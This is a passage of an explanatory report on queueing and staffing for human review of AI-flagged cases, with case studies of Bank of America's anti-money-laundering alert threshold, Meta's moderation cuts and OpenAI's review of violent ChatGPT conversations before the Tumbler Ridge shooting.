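The average wait, counting cases that a reviewer opens immediately as zero, is

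W = C × h/(n − a).

The term n − a is the number of spare reviewers, which is 1 for a team of ten and 3 for a team of twelve.

| Reviewers | Utilisation | Flags that have to wait | Average wait | Average backlog | Flags that wait over 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 67% | 4.0 minutes | 6.0 | 5.5% |
| 11 | 82% | 43% | 1.3 minutes | 1.9 | 0.3% |
| 12 | 75% | 27% | 0.5 minutes | 0.8 | 0.01% |

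If twelve reviewers are idle for a quarter of their time, cutting two of them would make the average wait more than seven times as long. The new average of four minutes may still be acceptable.

The smaller team would also have much less spare capacity to absorb problems. If reading earlier conversations added 30 seconds to each case, the average wait would rise from 0.5 to 1.1 minutes with twelve reviewers, but from 4 to 24 minutes with ten.

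At the same utilisation, flags wait less time with a larger team, because larger teams absorb random variation better. A hundred reviewers who receive 900 flags an hour are also busy 90% of the time, but each flag waits only about eight seconds on average.

Most of the assumptions behind Erlang C don't hold for real review teams. The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times follow an exponential distribution (many short cases and a few very long ones), and that any reviewer can take any case. It also assumes that reviewers take the oldest case first and that cases stay in the queue until someone reads them.

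### Nights, bursts and languages

Suppose each reviewer can check 10 flags an hour. Four reviewers work from midnight to 8 a.m., when 60 flags arrive an hour, and twelve work the other sixteen hours, when 90 arrive an hour. Over the whole day, the reviewers have time for 2,240 flags and receive 1,920, a utilisation of 86%. But the backlog grows by 20 flags an hour overnight and reaches 160 by 8 a.m. The day staff can clear only 30 more flags an hour than arrive, so they don't catch up until about 1:20 p.m.

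Bursts have a similar effect. If a news event produces 100 extra flags at once, ten reviewers who can together handle ten extra cases an hour need about ten hours to clear them, while twelve reviewers would need a little over three.

Specialist skills split one large team into several small ones. Suppose 18 of the 90 flags an hour are in Spanish, and two of the ten reviewers read only those while the other eight read the rest. Utilisation stays at 90% in both groups, but the average wait rises from 4 minutes to about 26 for the Spanish flags and 5 for the others. A language with nine flags an hour and only one reviewer would have an average wait of 54 minutes during her shift, and nobody would read its flags the rest of the time.

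*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that Facebook built because its moderation queues did not fit standard formulas. Volume and staffing changed over time, the harm from a delay depended on how many people saw the post, and nobody knew how severe a post was until someone reviewed it. The simulator replays past cases one by one, accounting for reviewers' schedules, their language skills and transfers between queues.

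In one example, managers considered moving a queue to reviewers in Texas. The move would increase the reviewers' work by about 3%, from 1,601 to 1,653 hours. With 1,660 hours of reviewer time available, utilisation would rise from 96.4% to 99.6%. The average time from arrival to decision would increase about sevenfold, from 189 to 1,343 seconds.

These results are simulated, and Facebook disguised the values on the paper's charts to protect company information, so the general pattern is more reliable than the exact figures. The simulator also takes handling times and correct labels from past records, so it can't show whether busier reviewers make more mistakes.

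### The wait after escalation

Escalated cases join a second queue, often for a much smaller team. Suppose the reviewers escalate 5% of their 90 flags an hour to one senior colleague, who needs 12 minutes for each. She is busy 90% of the time, like the ten reviewers, but by the same formula her cases wait an average of 1 hour 48 minutes. A threat that passed through the first queue in four minutes could then wait for hours in the second. The company would miss this delay if it measured only the time to first review.

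This 108-minute wait is very sensitive to the reviewers' judgement about what to escalate. It would fall to 31 minutes if they escalated 4% of flags, but at 6% the senior colleague could never catch up. At the original escalation rate, adding a second senior reviewer would cut the wait to three minutes.

If the company doesn't hire more staff, its managers may ask reviewers to escalate less. The escalation queue would then move faster, but reviewers would close more real threats without escalating them.

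### Four responses to overload

A team with more cases than it can review may let cases wait, read faster, raise the escalation threshold or release cases unreviewed. The first two can happen without anyone deciding on them, because cases wait by default and reviewers who can see the backlog may speed up on their own.

The table shows how each response would affect eight reviewers who receive 90 flags an hour. The responses in the last three rows bring their utilisation down to 90%.

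| Response | What happens | Main errors at the chatbot company |
|---|---|---|
| Let cases wait | The backlog grows by ten an hour | Reviewers recognise threats too late to stop them |
| Read faster | Handling time falls from 6 minutes to 4 minutes 48 seconds | Missed threats and false alarms may both rise |
| Raise the threshold | The software flags 72 conversations an hour instead of 90 | False negatives among threats with lower scores |
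| Release cases unreviewed | The company closes 18 flags an hour unread | False negatives at any score |

The errors would be different at an organisation where nothing happens without a reviewer's approval, because a delay there works like a temporary refusal. The effect of releasing a case depends on what the software does next. In Michigan, where MiDAS treated a failure to respond as fraud, the lack of human review produced false positives.

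As in the earlier worked example, raising the threshold usually misses fewer threats than closing the same number of flags at random, because a useful classifier gives most threats higher scores.

Unlike a higher threshold, random release doesn't repeatedly exclude the same kinds of conversation. If the classifier gives low scores to threats in a particular dialect, reviewers may never see one under a higher threshold, but some would still reach them under random release. The company would also have a record of the flags it closed unread and could check a sample later.

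### A threshold that changes with the backlog

*Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) uses a mathematical model to study how high the threshold should be at a given moment. In the model, software gives each case a risk score and either decides the case or passes it to a person. The software goes through periods of "drift", when it makes more errors at the same scores because the cases have changed. For example, a threat classifier might start to fail when users adopt new slang.

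The best policy passes a case to a person when

expected cost of the software's error ≥ cost of a review + cost of the delay that one more case adds.

Suppose the expected cost of an error is 50s² for a case with score s, as in the paper's simulation, and a review costs 2. With no delay cost, people should review every case that scores at least 0.2, because 50 × 0.2² = 2. If the backlog is so long that one more case adds 6 in delay costs, the threshold rises to 0.4. If drift then doubles the cost of errors to 100s², the threshold falls to about 0.28.

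Wang and Rachev prove that the best threshold in their model never falls as the backlog grows. Their result for drift needs an extra assumption. During drift, more cases need review, so the queue will probably get longer, which is a reason to raise the threshold. The threshold should fall only if the extra risk of errors outweighs the extra congestion.

They also identify a limit that no adjustment can overcome. An organisation that sets a maximum acceptable risk must send at least a certain number of cases to reviewers. Suppose this minimum is 60 an hour during normal periods (80% of the time) and 150 an hour during drift. The average is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 150 = 78 an hour. Eight reviewers who together handle 80 an hour could keep up in the long run, although their backlog would grow by 70 an hour during drift. Seven reviewers, handling 70 an hour, would eventually have to exceed the maximum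 risk or let the backlog grow forever.

These results are theoretical and assume that reviewers are always right and always work at the same speed. The paper's simulation is also poor evidence of how much a changing threshold would lower the average cost. It reports an average cost of 58.37 for a fixed threshold and 26.05 for the best changing one. But the fixed threshold left an average of only 0.22 cases with the reviewers, which suggests that it was far too high and contradicts the paper's explanation that it built up massive queues. The paper also gives the reviewers' capacity as 7.5 cases a minute, but five people handling 1.2 cases a minute each can handle only 6. With that lower capacity and the paper's other parameters, a fixed threshold of 0.3 would have an average cost of about 23, less than the policy the paper calls optimal.

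A changing threshold would also make review depend on timing. The chatbot company might review a conversation that scored 0.82 on a quiet morning but not an identical one on a busy evening. It would need to record every change to the threshold to be able to explain later why a reviewer saw only one of them.

### Adding an AI filter before the reviewer

Some organisations use a second AI system to check the first one's work before a person sees it. *When to Screen, When to Bypass* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) models this arrangement as a network of queues. AI "workers" produce outputs such as code or customer replies, and a language model acting as a "judge" can return them for rework. People give final approval and can also send outputs back.

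In one of their numerical examples, 30% of outputs are wrong, and the judge rejects 10% of the correct outputs and accepts 20% of the wrong ones. Of 100 outputs, the judge passes 69 to the human reviewers, including 6 that are wrong, and returns 31, including 7 that are correct.

If people have time to review only 69 outputs, they approve 63 correct ones when the judge screens them first, compared with about 48 when it doesn't. But if people have time to review all 100, they approve 70 without the judge and only 63 with it, because it sends 7 correct outputs back to the AI workers to redo. The same judge can therefore raise or lower the number of finished outputs, depending on whether people or AI workers are in short supply.

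Lin and Zhang derive how much work the judge should screen as the number of human reviewers grows. When there are few reviewers, the judge should screen everything. Once the judge reaches capacity, additional reviewers should take unscreened work. When the AI workers become the bottleneck, the organisation should use the judge less, even if the judge has spare capacity, and when people can review everything, it should stop using the judge. In the example, these changes come at about 6, 7 and 10 units of human capacity.

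In simulations, policies that screened everything or nothing made queues grow continually at some staffing levels. A policy that sent the right share of outputs to the judge but let AI workers start a new task whenever they were free had the same problem. Limiting how much work enters the system prevented this. A company that uses AI to write code would therefore leave some of its AI capacity idle when reviewers cannot keep up.

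These results are also theoretical, and the model assumes that human reviewers never make mistakes. In the example, the judge reduces the share of wrong outputs that reviewers see from 30% to about 9%. If the prevalence effect applies here, the judge could make reviewers less accurate while shortening their queue.

### When triage puts an urgent case last

Triage means ranking cases by urgency so that people see the most serious first. A case that the software wrongly ranks as low risk is still in line for review but waits behind every case ranked above it. *When AI Is Not Enough* (Cai and Zychlinski) studies this in a model of a radiology department where AI sorts scans into a suspected-positive and a suspected-negative queue.

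In some of their examples, 15% of patients have the disease, and the AI correctly flags 90% of sick patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. Out of 1,000 patients, the first queue gets 135 who are sick and 85 who are healthy, and the second gets 15 who are sick and 765 who are healthy.

The following calculation applies those proportions to 90 scans an hour at six minutes each. Radiologists always take suspected-positive scans first.

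| Radiologists | Wait if they take the oldest scan first | Wait in the suspected-positive queue | Wait in the suspected-negative queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten, in a steady state | 4 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Eight, after eight hours | about 60 minutes | about 1 minute | about 80 minutes |

A sick patient whom the AI missed waits only a minute longer than without triage if there are ten radiologists, but about 20 minutes longer if there are eight. With eight, her wait also lengthens as the backlog grows, and her scan may go unread if the department never catches up. On average, sick patients still benefit, because the AI moves nine in ten of them to the front of the queue.

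Cai and Zychlinski show that radiologists should start with the suspected-negative queue, rather than the suspected-positive one, when the AI misses many sick patients and finding one is very valuable. Their model also includes a form of anchoring, in which radiologists take longer to correct a wrong AI label than to confirm a right one. If corrections took 2.2 times as long, the department could have a negative net benefit and might do better without AI triage.

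This is also a theoretical model, and it assumes that radiologists correct every AI error. In the model, anchoring slows them down but never leads them to a wrong diagnosis, whereas wrong suggestions misled even the experts in Dratsch's mammography experiment.

Social media platforms rank their queues as well. According to *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024), Meta orders moderation cases by predicted views, predicted severity and the time a review will take. A harmful post with a low predicted severity can therefore wait while reviewers read less harmful posts.

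One safeguard is to raise a case's priority as it waits. Makhijani and colleagues simulated this for reports that needed very quick review, using the formula

priority = predicted chance of escalation + α × a term that grows with waiting time.

A higher α meant that fewer cases missed their deadline, but the cases reviewers escalated took longer to resolve. The company has to choose how much delay to accept for cases the software rates as serious in order to limit the delay for cases it may have rated wrongly.

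### What happens when reviewers have less time

None of these models shows whether people judge worse when they hurry. Some of the best field evidence on this comes from US patent examiners, who spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Frakes and Wasserman. The patent office gives examiners less time per application when it promotes them.

In *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2014), Frakes and Wasserman used records of 1.4 million applications to follow individual examiners through these promotions, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). After a promotion, examiners scrutinised applications less and granted more of them. The additional patents were below average in quality.

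The patent office presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner must find a reason to reject it, such as an earlier invention that makes the new one obvious. An examiner with less time to search is therefore more likely to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman later estimated that doubling examination time would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in application and litigation costs, according to the legal review site Jotwell.

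This suggests that hurried reviewers tend to choose whichever decision takes less work. At the chatbot company, closing a flag may take one click while escalating it requires a written explanation, so haste would probably produce more false negatives. In Allegheny County, closing a "mandatory" case required a supervisor's approval, so haste might instead produce more unnecessary investigations.

The patent study compared the time the office allotted and did not record how long each examiner spent on an application. Promotion may also bring more confidence or less supervision, which could affect how many patents an examiner grants. The examiners also did not start from a machine's recommendation, so the study can't show whether time pressure increases automation bias.

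In *Impact of Workload on Service Time and Patient Safety*, Kc and Terwiesch (2009) found from records of patient transport and heart and chest surgery that hospital staff worked faster when their workload rose. A 20% higher load shortened transport trips by about 30 seconds, and a 10% higher load shortened surgical patients' stays by two days. But staff slowed down after long periods of high load, and sustained overwork was associated with a higher risk of death among surgical patients.

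This undermines Erlang C's assumption that handling time is fixed. A team may clear a short burst faster than the formula predicts, then fall further behind if the burst turns into a busy month. But Kc and Terwiesch did not measure how accurately people judged cases, and moving patients and caring for them after surgery are very different from reading flags. The hospitals also did not assign workloads at random, so the link between workload and deaths may have other causes.

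### Reviewing code that AI has written

Programmers usually have a colleague check their changes to shared code before adding them, and AI has greatly increased the number of changes to check. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a company with a "2x" AI mandate. The share of changes that received at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Towards the end of the study, the company began letting AI review and approve some changes by itself. He et al. conclude that the company kept pace by sending work around human reviewers, who did not get faster. In the terms used above, the company released cases unreviewed by people.

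AI-written changes that people reviewed received about 9% more human comments than other changes, and the company took about 20% longer to accept them after the first human review. The AI-written changes were also larger, with a median of 66 changed lines compared with 41, but the comparison of comments and review time adjusts for size.

The study covers one company and has no direct count of the defects that reviewers missed. Later repairs can reveal only the missed defects that somebody noticed. The 20% refers to elapsed time, including hours spent waiting for a change's author to reply, so it doesn't show how much longer reviewers spent reading.

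The evidence from public code projects is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analysed projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the changes with no sign of AI use, and this share held steady over the period. The rate for AI-written changes was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive contributors caused most of it. Among those the paper calls "fleet operators", the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The analysis recorded whether someone other than the author had formally reviewed a change, but could not measure how carefully they had read it.

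*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a study of developers, found no support for the idea that AI assistance removes the difficulty of handling more reviews. But its interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they are already struggling, so these teams would look overloaded even if it helped them.

Each AI-written change may also take more work to review. A study of 278,790 review conversations, cited in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), found that people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. Extra rounds are only a rough guide to extra minutes, but any increase in review time would add to the effect of a higher volume. If a team received 50% more changes and each took 12% longer to review, its workload would rise by 68%, because the two increases multiply. Ten reviewers who had been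 busy 60% of the time would then have slightly more work than they could do.

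## What happened where there were too few staff for the alerts?

An organisation that receives more alerts than its staff can read may keep its alert threshold high, which shortens the queue but means staff miss cases they would have found. Bank of America did this for years, although its own tests showed that its software was filtering out many cases worth reporting. When the bank lowered the threshold, it projected needing about 750 more staff.

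Under US law, a bank must report transactions of $5,000 or more if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they involve criminal money, are meant to evade the reporting rules or have no apparent lawful purpose. It generally must file this suspicious activity report within 30 days of first detecting the facts. The reports go to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury that shares them with law enforcement.

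Bank of America admitted in FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026) that it had willfully violated the law from at least January 2018 to July 2025. "Willfully" here includes reckless disregard, so the admission does not establish that anyone at the bank knew it was breaking the law. The penalty was $1.2 billion. According to KSAT's *US hits Bank of America with $1.2 billion fine* (2026), that includes $750 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks and had brought its own case.

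### Twenty points in thirteen months

The bank's monitoring software, Event Processor, generally grouped alerts by customer instead of sending them to investigators one at a time. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America* (2026), a lawyers' guide to FinCEN's order, explains that the software scored the alerts and opened a case only when a customer's alerts reached 20 points within 13 months.

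Grouping alerts can help investigators judge them, because thirty cash deposits in different cities may form a pattern even if one deposit means nothing by itself. But the method works only if the points reflect the risk. Suppose a customer sets off one alert a month, each worth one point. The total for any 13 months is 13, so no investigator will ever see the customer, even if the alerts continue for years. If each alert were worth two points, the total would reach 20 in the tenth month, but the customer could have been laundering money for nine months before anyone looked.

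The bank repeatedly found in tests that Event Processor gave certain high-risk factors only one point. FinCEN's order describes the 20-point threshold as "initially set by stakeholder judgment", and the bank kept it until December 2023. When the bank tested groups that scored just below the threshold, 38% to 45% led to a suspicious activity report.

An investigator who opened those groups would therefore have found something to report in about two out of five. The rate was probably lower among groups with only a few points, so it can't be applied to everything the software held back. Any threshold will miss some reportable activity, but a bank needs to decide how much it is prepared to miss. According to Legal 500, Bank of America had no objective limit for most of the period.

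In 2021 the bank recalibrated the points, which lowered them overall. It presented the change as "case load reduction" with a "permissible" loss of reports. Lowering the points has the same effect as raising the threshold. If a bank halved the points for every alert, a customer would need twice as many alerts to reach the threshold of 20, but an auditor who checked only the threshold would see no change.

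In 2023 the bank's global head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had revealed gaps in the system. The new test's conclusion was that Event Processor was "working as intended". If managers repeat tests only when the results are unwelcome, they will eventually get some welcome results by chance, although there can be good reasons to repeat a test, such as a mistake in the original sample.

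### What a lower threshold would cost

The bank expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations*. This would roughly double the volume. Divided among 750 additional staff, the added work is about 21 investigations per person a month, or one each working day. If 38% of those investigations found something to report, each additional employee would find something every two or three days.

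Legal 500 reports that FinCEN found the bank had probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars in compliance costs. The staffing figure alone makes that plausible. If each additional employee cost $100,000 a year, 750 would cost $75 million a year, or $300 million over four years.

After lowering the threshold, the bank searched its past alerts once and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports, covering almost $4 billion. That averages about $450,000 a report, although a few very large cases may account for much of the total.

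The 8,900 reports found by the search are probably not all that the old threshold missed. At a yield of 38%, 16,000 extra investigations a month would produce about 6,000 reports a month, so 8,900 is only about six weeks' worth. Either the search covered a small part of the old alerts, or most of the extra investigations would have had a much lower yield than the groups just below the threshold. If the second explanation is right, the bank could have lowered the threshold slightly, hired fewer people and still caught many of the missing reports.

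These figures don't prove that a staff shortage led the bank to choose 20 points originally, but there is stronger evidence that staffing affected its later decisions. By 2021 the bank was adjusting the software with its caseload in mind, and FinCEN found that managers focused on resources when they should have been fixing the problem. Treasury officials also said that the bank had put revenue ahead of resources for compliance, according to IBTimes Australia's *Bank of America Hit With $1.2 Billion Penalty Over Money Laundering Failures*.

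The threshold also affected the bank's brokerage business, Merrill Lynch. InvestmentNews' *Merrill Lynch, BofA's brokerage arm, hit with $7.5M SEC fine* describes how Merrill left most of its anti-money-laundering work to the parent bank and Event Processor between 2020 and 2024. The Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, fined Merrill over missed reports, and Merrill neither admitted nor denied wrongdoing. A company that relies on another company's alert system is also subject to that system's threshold, and may not know how many alerts fall below it.

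### Alerts without a case and alerts without an investigator

A customer whose alerts totaled 19 points had no case for an investigator to open. Other alerts passed the threshold but then waited for someone to read them. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, a guide to the regulators' orders, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) report that 200,000 of the bank's alerts had no assigned investigator in 2024. They attribute this backlog to a lack of staff.

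The bank needed to add investigators and lower the threshold at the same time. More investigators would have reduced the backlog of 200,000 alerts, but they would never have seen the customer with 19 points unless the threshold was lowered too. That customer would then have had a case, but without the extra investigators it might only have joined the backlog.

The backlog appeared in 2024, just after the bank lowered its threshold in December 2023. This timing suggests that the bank was already short of staff, but that the shortage could be measured only when the lower threshold added previously unseen alerts to the queue. The backlog might also have grown because investigators left or because each case took longer.

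It is hard to tell how long those alerts would have waited. The bank had been completing about 16,000 investigations a month, if an extra 16,000 would have doubled the volume. At that rate, 200,000 separate investigations would take about a year. But Event Processor grouped alerts into cases. If each case contained ten alerts, the backlog was 20,000 cases and would take about five weeks. An organisation that reports its backlog therefore needs to count cases as well as alerts, and to give the age of the oldest.

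One widely reported figure may combine the two problems. Crowley and Priamursky write that, of the suspicious activity its system captured from 2019 to 2023, the bank never escalated 18% to 44% to investigation. Lowenstein Sandler's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (2026), from the same law firm, instead describes the 18% to 44% as potentially suspicious activity that the bank did not report, because the software did not create cases and there were too few investigators for the cases that were open. On that reading, the range is a poor measure of how many alerts the threshold held back, because some of the missing reports belonged to cases that nobody had time to finish.

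Managers can see a backlog on any report that counts waiting cases, but a strict threshold makes the same report look better. To find what the threshold excludes, a bank has to investigate a sample of the groups below it. Bank of America did this, and its tests gave it the information it needed to correct the threshold years before it did so.

Another warning was that, for several years, law enforcement inquiries, subpoenas and other outside events prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. The bank could have checked how many of those customers already had alerts in Event Processor and how many points they had. If most had been just below 20 points, that would have been further evidence that the threshold was too high. If they had no alerts, the threshold would not have been why the bank missed them, and it would have needed new rules to detect them.

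### Failures that more investigators would not have fixed

Some of the bank's failures happened before the threshold mattered, because Event Processor gave only limited coverage to deposits of money orders and similar instruments. Between October 2020 and May 2025, two online car auction companies received more than 680,000 money orders, which FinCEN sorted into about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million in total. Many were in sequence, were for round amounts, and added up to just under $3,000, the level at which the rules require identification. This fits a known scheme in which criminals buy cars with illegal money and export them.

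In 2022 compliance employees recommended closing the accounts of one of these customers, citing more than 100 money-laundering cases and the bank's inability to understand where the customer's money came from. The team responsible for the relationship objected, calling the customer "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. FinCEN says that closer monitoring or limits on certain products can be enough without closing an account, but the suspicious money orders continued for another two years. Investigators had read the cases and escalated the problem, and hiring more of them would not have given them the authority to close the accounts.

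One of the bank's time-saving features could also repeat a reviewer's mistake. Crowley and Priamursky describe a system that automatically released a payment if its alert matched criteria that an analyst had previously cleared as a false positive. This saves staff from rereading the same harmless alert. But if an analyst wrongly cleared one alert and 500 later payments matched it, the bank would release all 500 without review, and its records would show only one human decision. A bank can limit the damage by making such clearances expire and checking a sample of the payments they release.

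The bank also scored some risk factors at zero for certain exempt customers, so those factors could never help a group reach 20 points. These factors included cash machine use and "structuring", which means splitting a large transaction into smaller ones to avoid a reporting rule.

Crowley and Priamursky say it is unclear whether Bank of America used AI, and they describe its systems as following rules that investigators had programmed. Staff could therefore have worked out exactly why a customer had 19 points, which is often impossible with a machine-learning model. Crowley and Priamursky argue that AI tools carry more risk because their reasoning is harder to check. That may be true, but the bank had already found the main fault through testing, and being able to explain scores more easily would not have given it more investigators.

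### The bank's response

In December 2024, almost two years before the fine, the OCC (2024) ordered Bank of America to fix its programme, citing late reports and concerns about staffing and training, among other problems. In October 2026 the OCC said that the bank had completed few of the important steps and was still failing to escalate suspicious activity more than a year after the order, according to *OCC Hits Bank of America With Record $750 Million Penalty* (2026). The OCC also found that the official in charge of compliance and their staff lacked the necessary skills, and that the bank's auditors had missed problems examiners later found.

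In a statement KSAT published, the bank said it had invested billions of dollars in technology and dedicated thousands of employees to fighting financial crime, and that its team was "far along" with the work regulators had asked for. That spending doesn't contradict the finding that it had too few investigators, because a bank that buys software to detect more suspicious activity usually needs more people to investigate the alerts, at least until the software also raises fewer false alarms.

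FinCEN found that customers who claimed to sell electronics or provide logistics were making payments typical of Chinese money-laundering networks, such as paying off credit cards belonging to unrelated people and wiring money to China "for goods". Many of these transactions took place even after the bank had lowered its monitoring thresholds, Legal 500 reports.

FinCEN's order requires the bank to hire an outside consultant to assess whether its monitoring technology works. The consultant could also assess whether staffing is adequate, by measuring how long cases wait and checking whether investigators reach the same decision when they have more time.

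### TD Bank

Canada's TD Bank settled with US authorities for about $3 billion in 2024, according to KSAT. FinCEN's share was $1.3 billion, IBTimes Australia reports. TD's US business also pleaded guilty to criminal charges, and the OCC capped the total assets of its two US banks.

The US Justice Department said that TD left about 92% of its transaction volume unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. It also said that executives enforced a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets were not supposed to grow from year to year even as profits and risks did.

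Both banks held down the cost of compliance, but this caused problems at different stages. Bank of America's software raised alerts that did not become cases, while most of TD's transactions could not trigger an alert because its software did not monitor them. Testing groups just below a threshold revealed the problem at Bank of America but would have missed most of the problem at TD. To find it, TD had to compare the transactions it processed with those its software monitored.

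### Meta's smaller moderation teams

Meta introduced more advanced AI moderation on Facebook and Instagram in March 2026 and made deep cuts to its staff. In November, employees told *The Guardian* that layoffs had reduced some moderation groups by half or two-thirds, leaving "skeleton teams". They said the automated tools struggled with nuance, especially in languages other than English, and quickly removed legitimate posts. They also said people who lost posts or accounts had few ways to appeal.

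If a team's workload stays the same, halving its staff doubles its utilisation, and cutting two-thirds triples it. A team that had been busy 45% of the time would be busy 90% of the time after losing half its staff, and would have 35% more work than it could do after losing two-thirds. AI can prevent this by taking over some of the cases, but it will probably take the easy ones first. Suppose AI handles half of a team's cases, and the rest take nine minutes each instead of the previous average of six. The remaining work is then 75% of what it was, so a team half the size would be 50% busier than before.

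When nobody at Bank of America read an alert, the transaction usually went through, which could produce a false negative. At Meta, too few staff can instead leave false positives uncorrected, because when AI wrongly bans someone from Instagram, the ban stays until a person or another system reverses it.

An appeal works as a flag from the affected user. It gives the reviewer information that the AI may have lacked, such as that a post was quoting a slur in order to criticise it. But appeals reveal only mistakes that someone objects to. Nobody who posts a real threat will complain that Meta left it up, and some wrongly banned users will give up on appealing, particularly if the form is in a language they don't read well.

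A Meta spokesperson told *The Guardian* that users could appeal the company's decisions, and Meta denied political bias. The spokesperson also said that Meta's newer AI systems made 13% fewer mistakes on average than human reviewers in tests and caught 10% more violations.

### How AI can make fewer mistakes and still ban more people wrongly

Meta's two figures could both be correct even if its AI removed more harmless posts than people did. In the following invented example, people and AI each review the same 100,000 posts, 10,000 of which break the rules.

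| Reviewer | Violations caught | Violations missed | Harmless posts removed | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 7,000 | 3,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| AI | 7,700 | 2,300 | 1,180 | 3,480 |

The AI catches 10% more violations and makes 13% fewer mistakes in total, but it removes 18% more harmless posts. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much harm each mistake does, because a missed spam message and a permanently closed business account each count as one mistake in the total.

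An average can also hide differences between languages. Suppose people make mistakes on 10% of posts in every language, and 90% of posts are in English. If the AI makes mistakes on 8% of English posts and 15% of other posts, its average error rate is 8.7%, again 13% lower than people's. But speakers of other languages would face 50% more mistakes than before. Employees who complained about errors in other languages and a spokesperson who cited the average could both be right.

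Meta would also have to explain whose decisions counted as correct and which people it compared the AI with, because reviewers with six minutes and a full team may perform much better than those with two minutes after a layoff. The comparison would be more convincing if Meta published the number of test cases, the error rates for each language and separate results for wrongful removals.

### Did the staff cuts cause the errors?

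The employees' accounts are useful evidence about workloads, because the employees could see how many colleagues had left and what work was waiting. The accounts are weaker evidence about the overall error rate, because someone who handles complaints mainly sees the cases that went wrong. People who have watched their colleagues lose their jobs may also be more likely to blame the system that replaced them.

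Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025, about 18 a month, and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about 110 a month. But some of the 2026 cases came before Meta introduced the new AI in March, and more people may have reported takedowns as the group became better known. The count also doesn't show how many takedowns were mistakes.

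Even if errors did rise, simply comparing 2025 with 2026 can't separate the effects of the cuts from those of the new AI, because they arrived together. Some teams lost more staff than others, so Meta could learn more by comparing how their error rates changed. It would randomly sample cases decided before and after the cuts, then ask reviewers who did not know the original decision or date to judge them all by the same rules.

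Suppose the share of bans that were wrong rose from 4% to 6% in teams that kept all their staff, and from 4% to 9% in teams that lost two-thirds of theirs. Both groups received the new AI, so two percentage points of the rise in each group probably came from the AI or from something else that affected everyone, such as an election. The other three points in the reduced teams would be the estimated effect of the cuts.

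That estimate assumes that errors would have risen equally in both kinds of team without the cuts. If Meta cut most deeply where its AI worked best, the estimate would understate the harm from the cuts. If it cut mainly the teams for smaller languages, where employees say the AI works worst, the estimate could include errors that would have happened even with a full team. Comparing teams that work in the same language would help, as would several months of error rates from before the cuts.

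Meta could also measure the effect of the staffing cuts directly by sending a random sample of appeals to a fully staffed team. Suppose the AI wrongly bans 1,000 people who then appeal. If a full team would restore 800 of those accounts but the reduced team restores 300, the cuts have left 500 people wrongly banned. The other 200 would have stayed banned even with a full team.

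## How did OpenAI's human review of violent ChatGPT conversations work, and where did it fail?

In June 2025, OpenAI staff read Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT conversations about gun violence. Some wanted to warn the police, but the company only banned her account. In February 2026, she killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. A former OpenAI investigator has also described a backlog so long that staff didn't open a teenager's case until after the date he had given for an attack.

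### From flag to police referral

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the review process as it stood that April. Software uses classifiers, language models and lists of known harmful material to scan what users write and how they behave. Trained reviewers then read each flagged conversation in context, including any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case.

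Investigators examine a small share of cases in more depth and rate the risk against structured criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an "imminent and credible" risk of harm to others, it notifies the police.

Reviewers apply different standards for banning users and for referring them to the police. A user who breaks the rules on violence can be banned, but a referral also requires evidence that the user may soon hurt someone. Users can appeal a ban, but nobody outside the company can appeal a decision not to call the police, because they don't know it was made.

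### The decision in June 2025

Van Rootselaar described scenarios involving gun violence over several days that June, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises the Wall Street Journal's report. About a dozen OpenAI employees discussed the messages. Some saw them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, but the managers decided against it.

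OpenAI's vice president of global policy confirmed the main steps in a letter to Canada's AI minister 16 days after the shooting (O'Leary, 2026). She wrote that software had detected the account, people had reviewed it, and the company had banned it in June 2025. The reviewers had considered a referral, but the company "did not identify credible and imminent planning" that met its threshold. She did not mention the debate among staff.

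On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an education assistant at her former school, wounded at least 25 other people and died by suicide.

Four steps must succeed for review to stop a threat, and the first three did in June. The software flagged the account, people read it eight months before the attack, and at least some of them recognised the danger. More reviewers or a better classifier would not have changed the decision that followed.

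Nobody knows whether a referral would have prevented the shooting. Local police already knew about other worrying behaviour, according to Mother Jones' *The chilling role of ChatGPT in mass shootings and other violence* (2026). A report from OpenAI might have prompted them to act, or they might have added it to a file they had already judged insufficient. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox, according to The Decoder. OpenAI judged the threat's credibility from her chats alone, but the police could have combined them with what they already knew. This is an argument for referring some cases even when the chats alone leave the threat in doubt.

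### What "credible and imminent" leaves out

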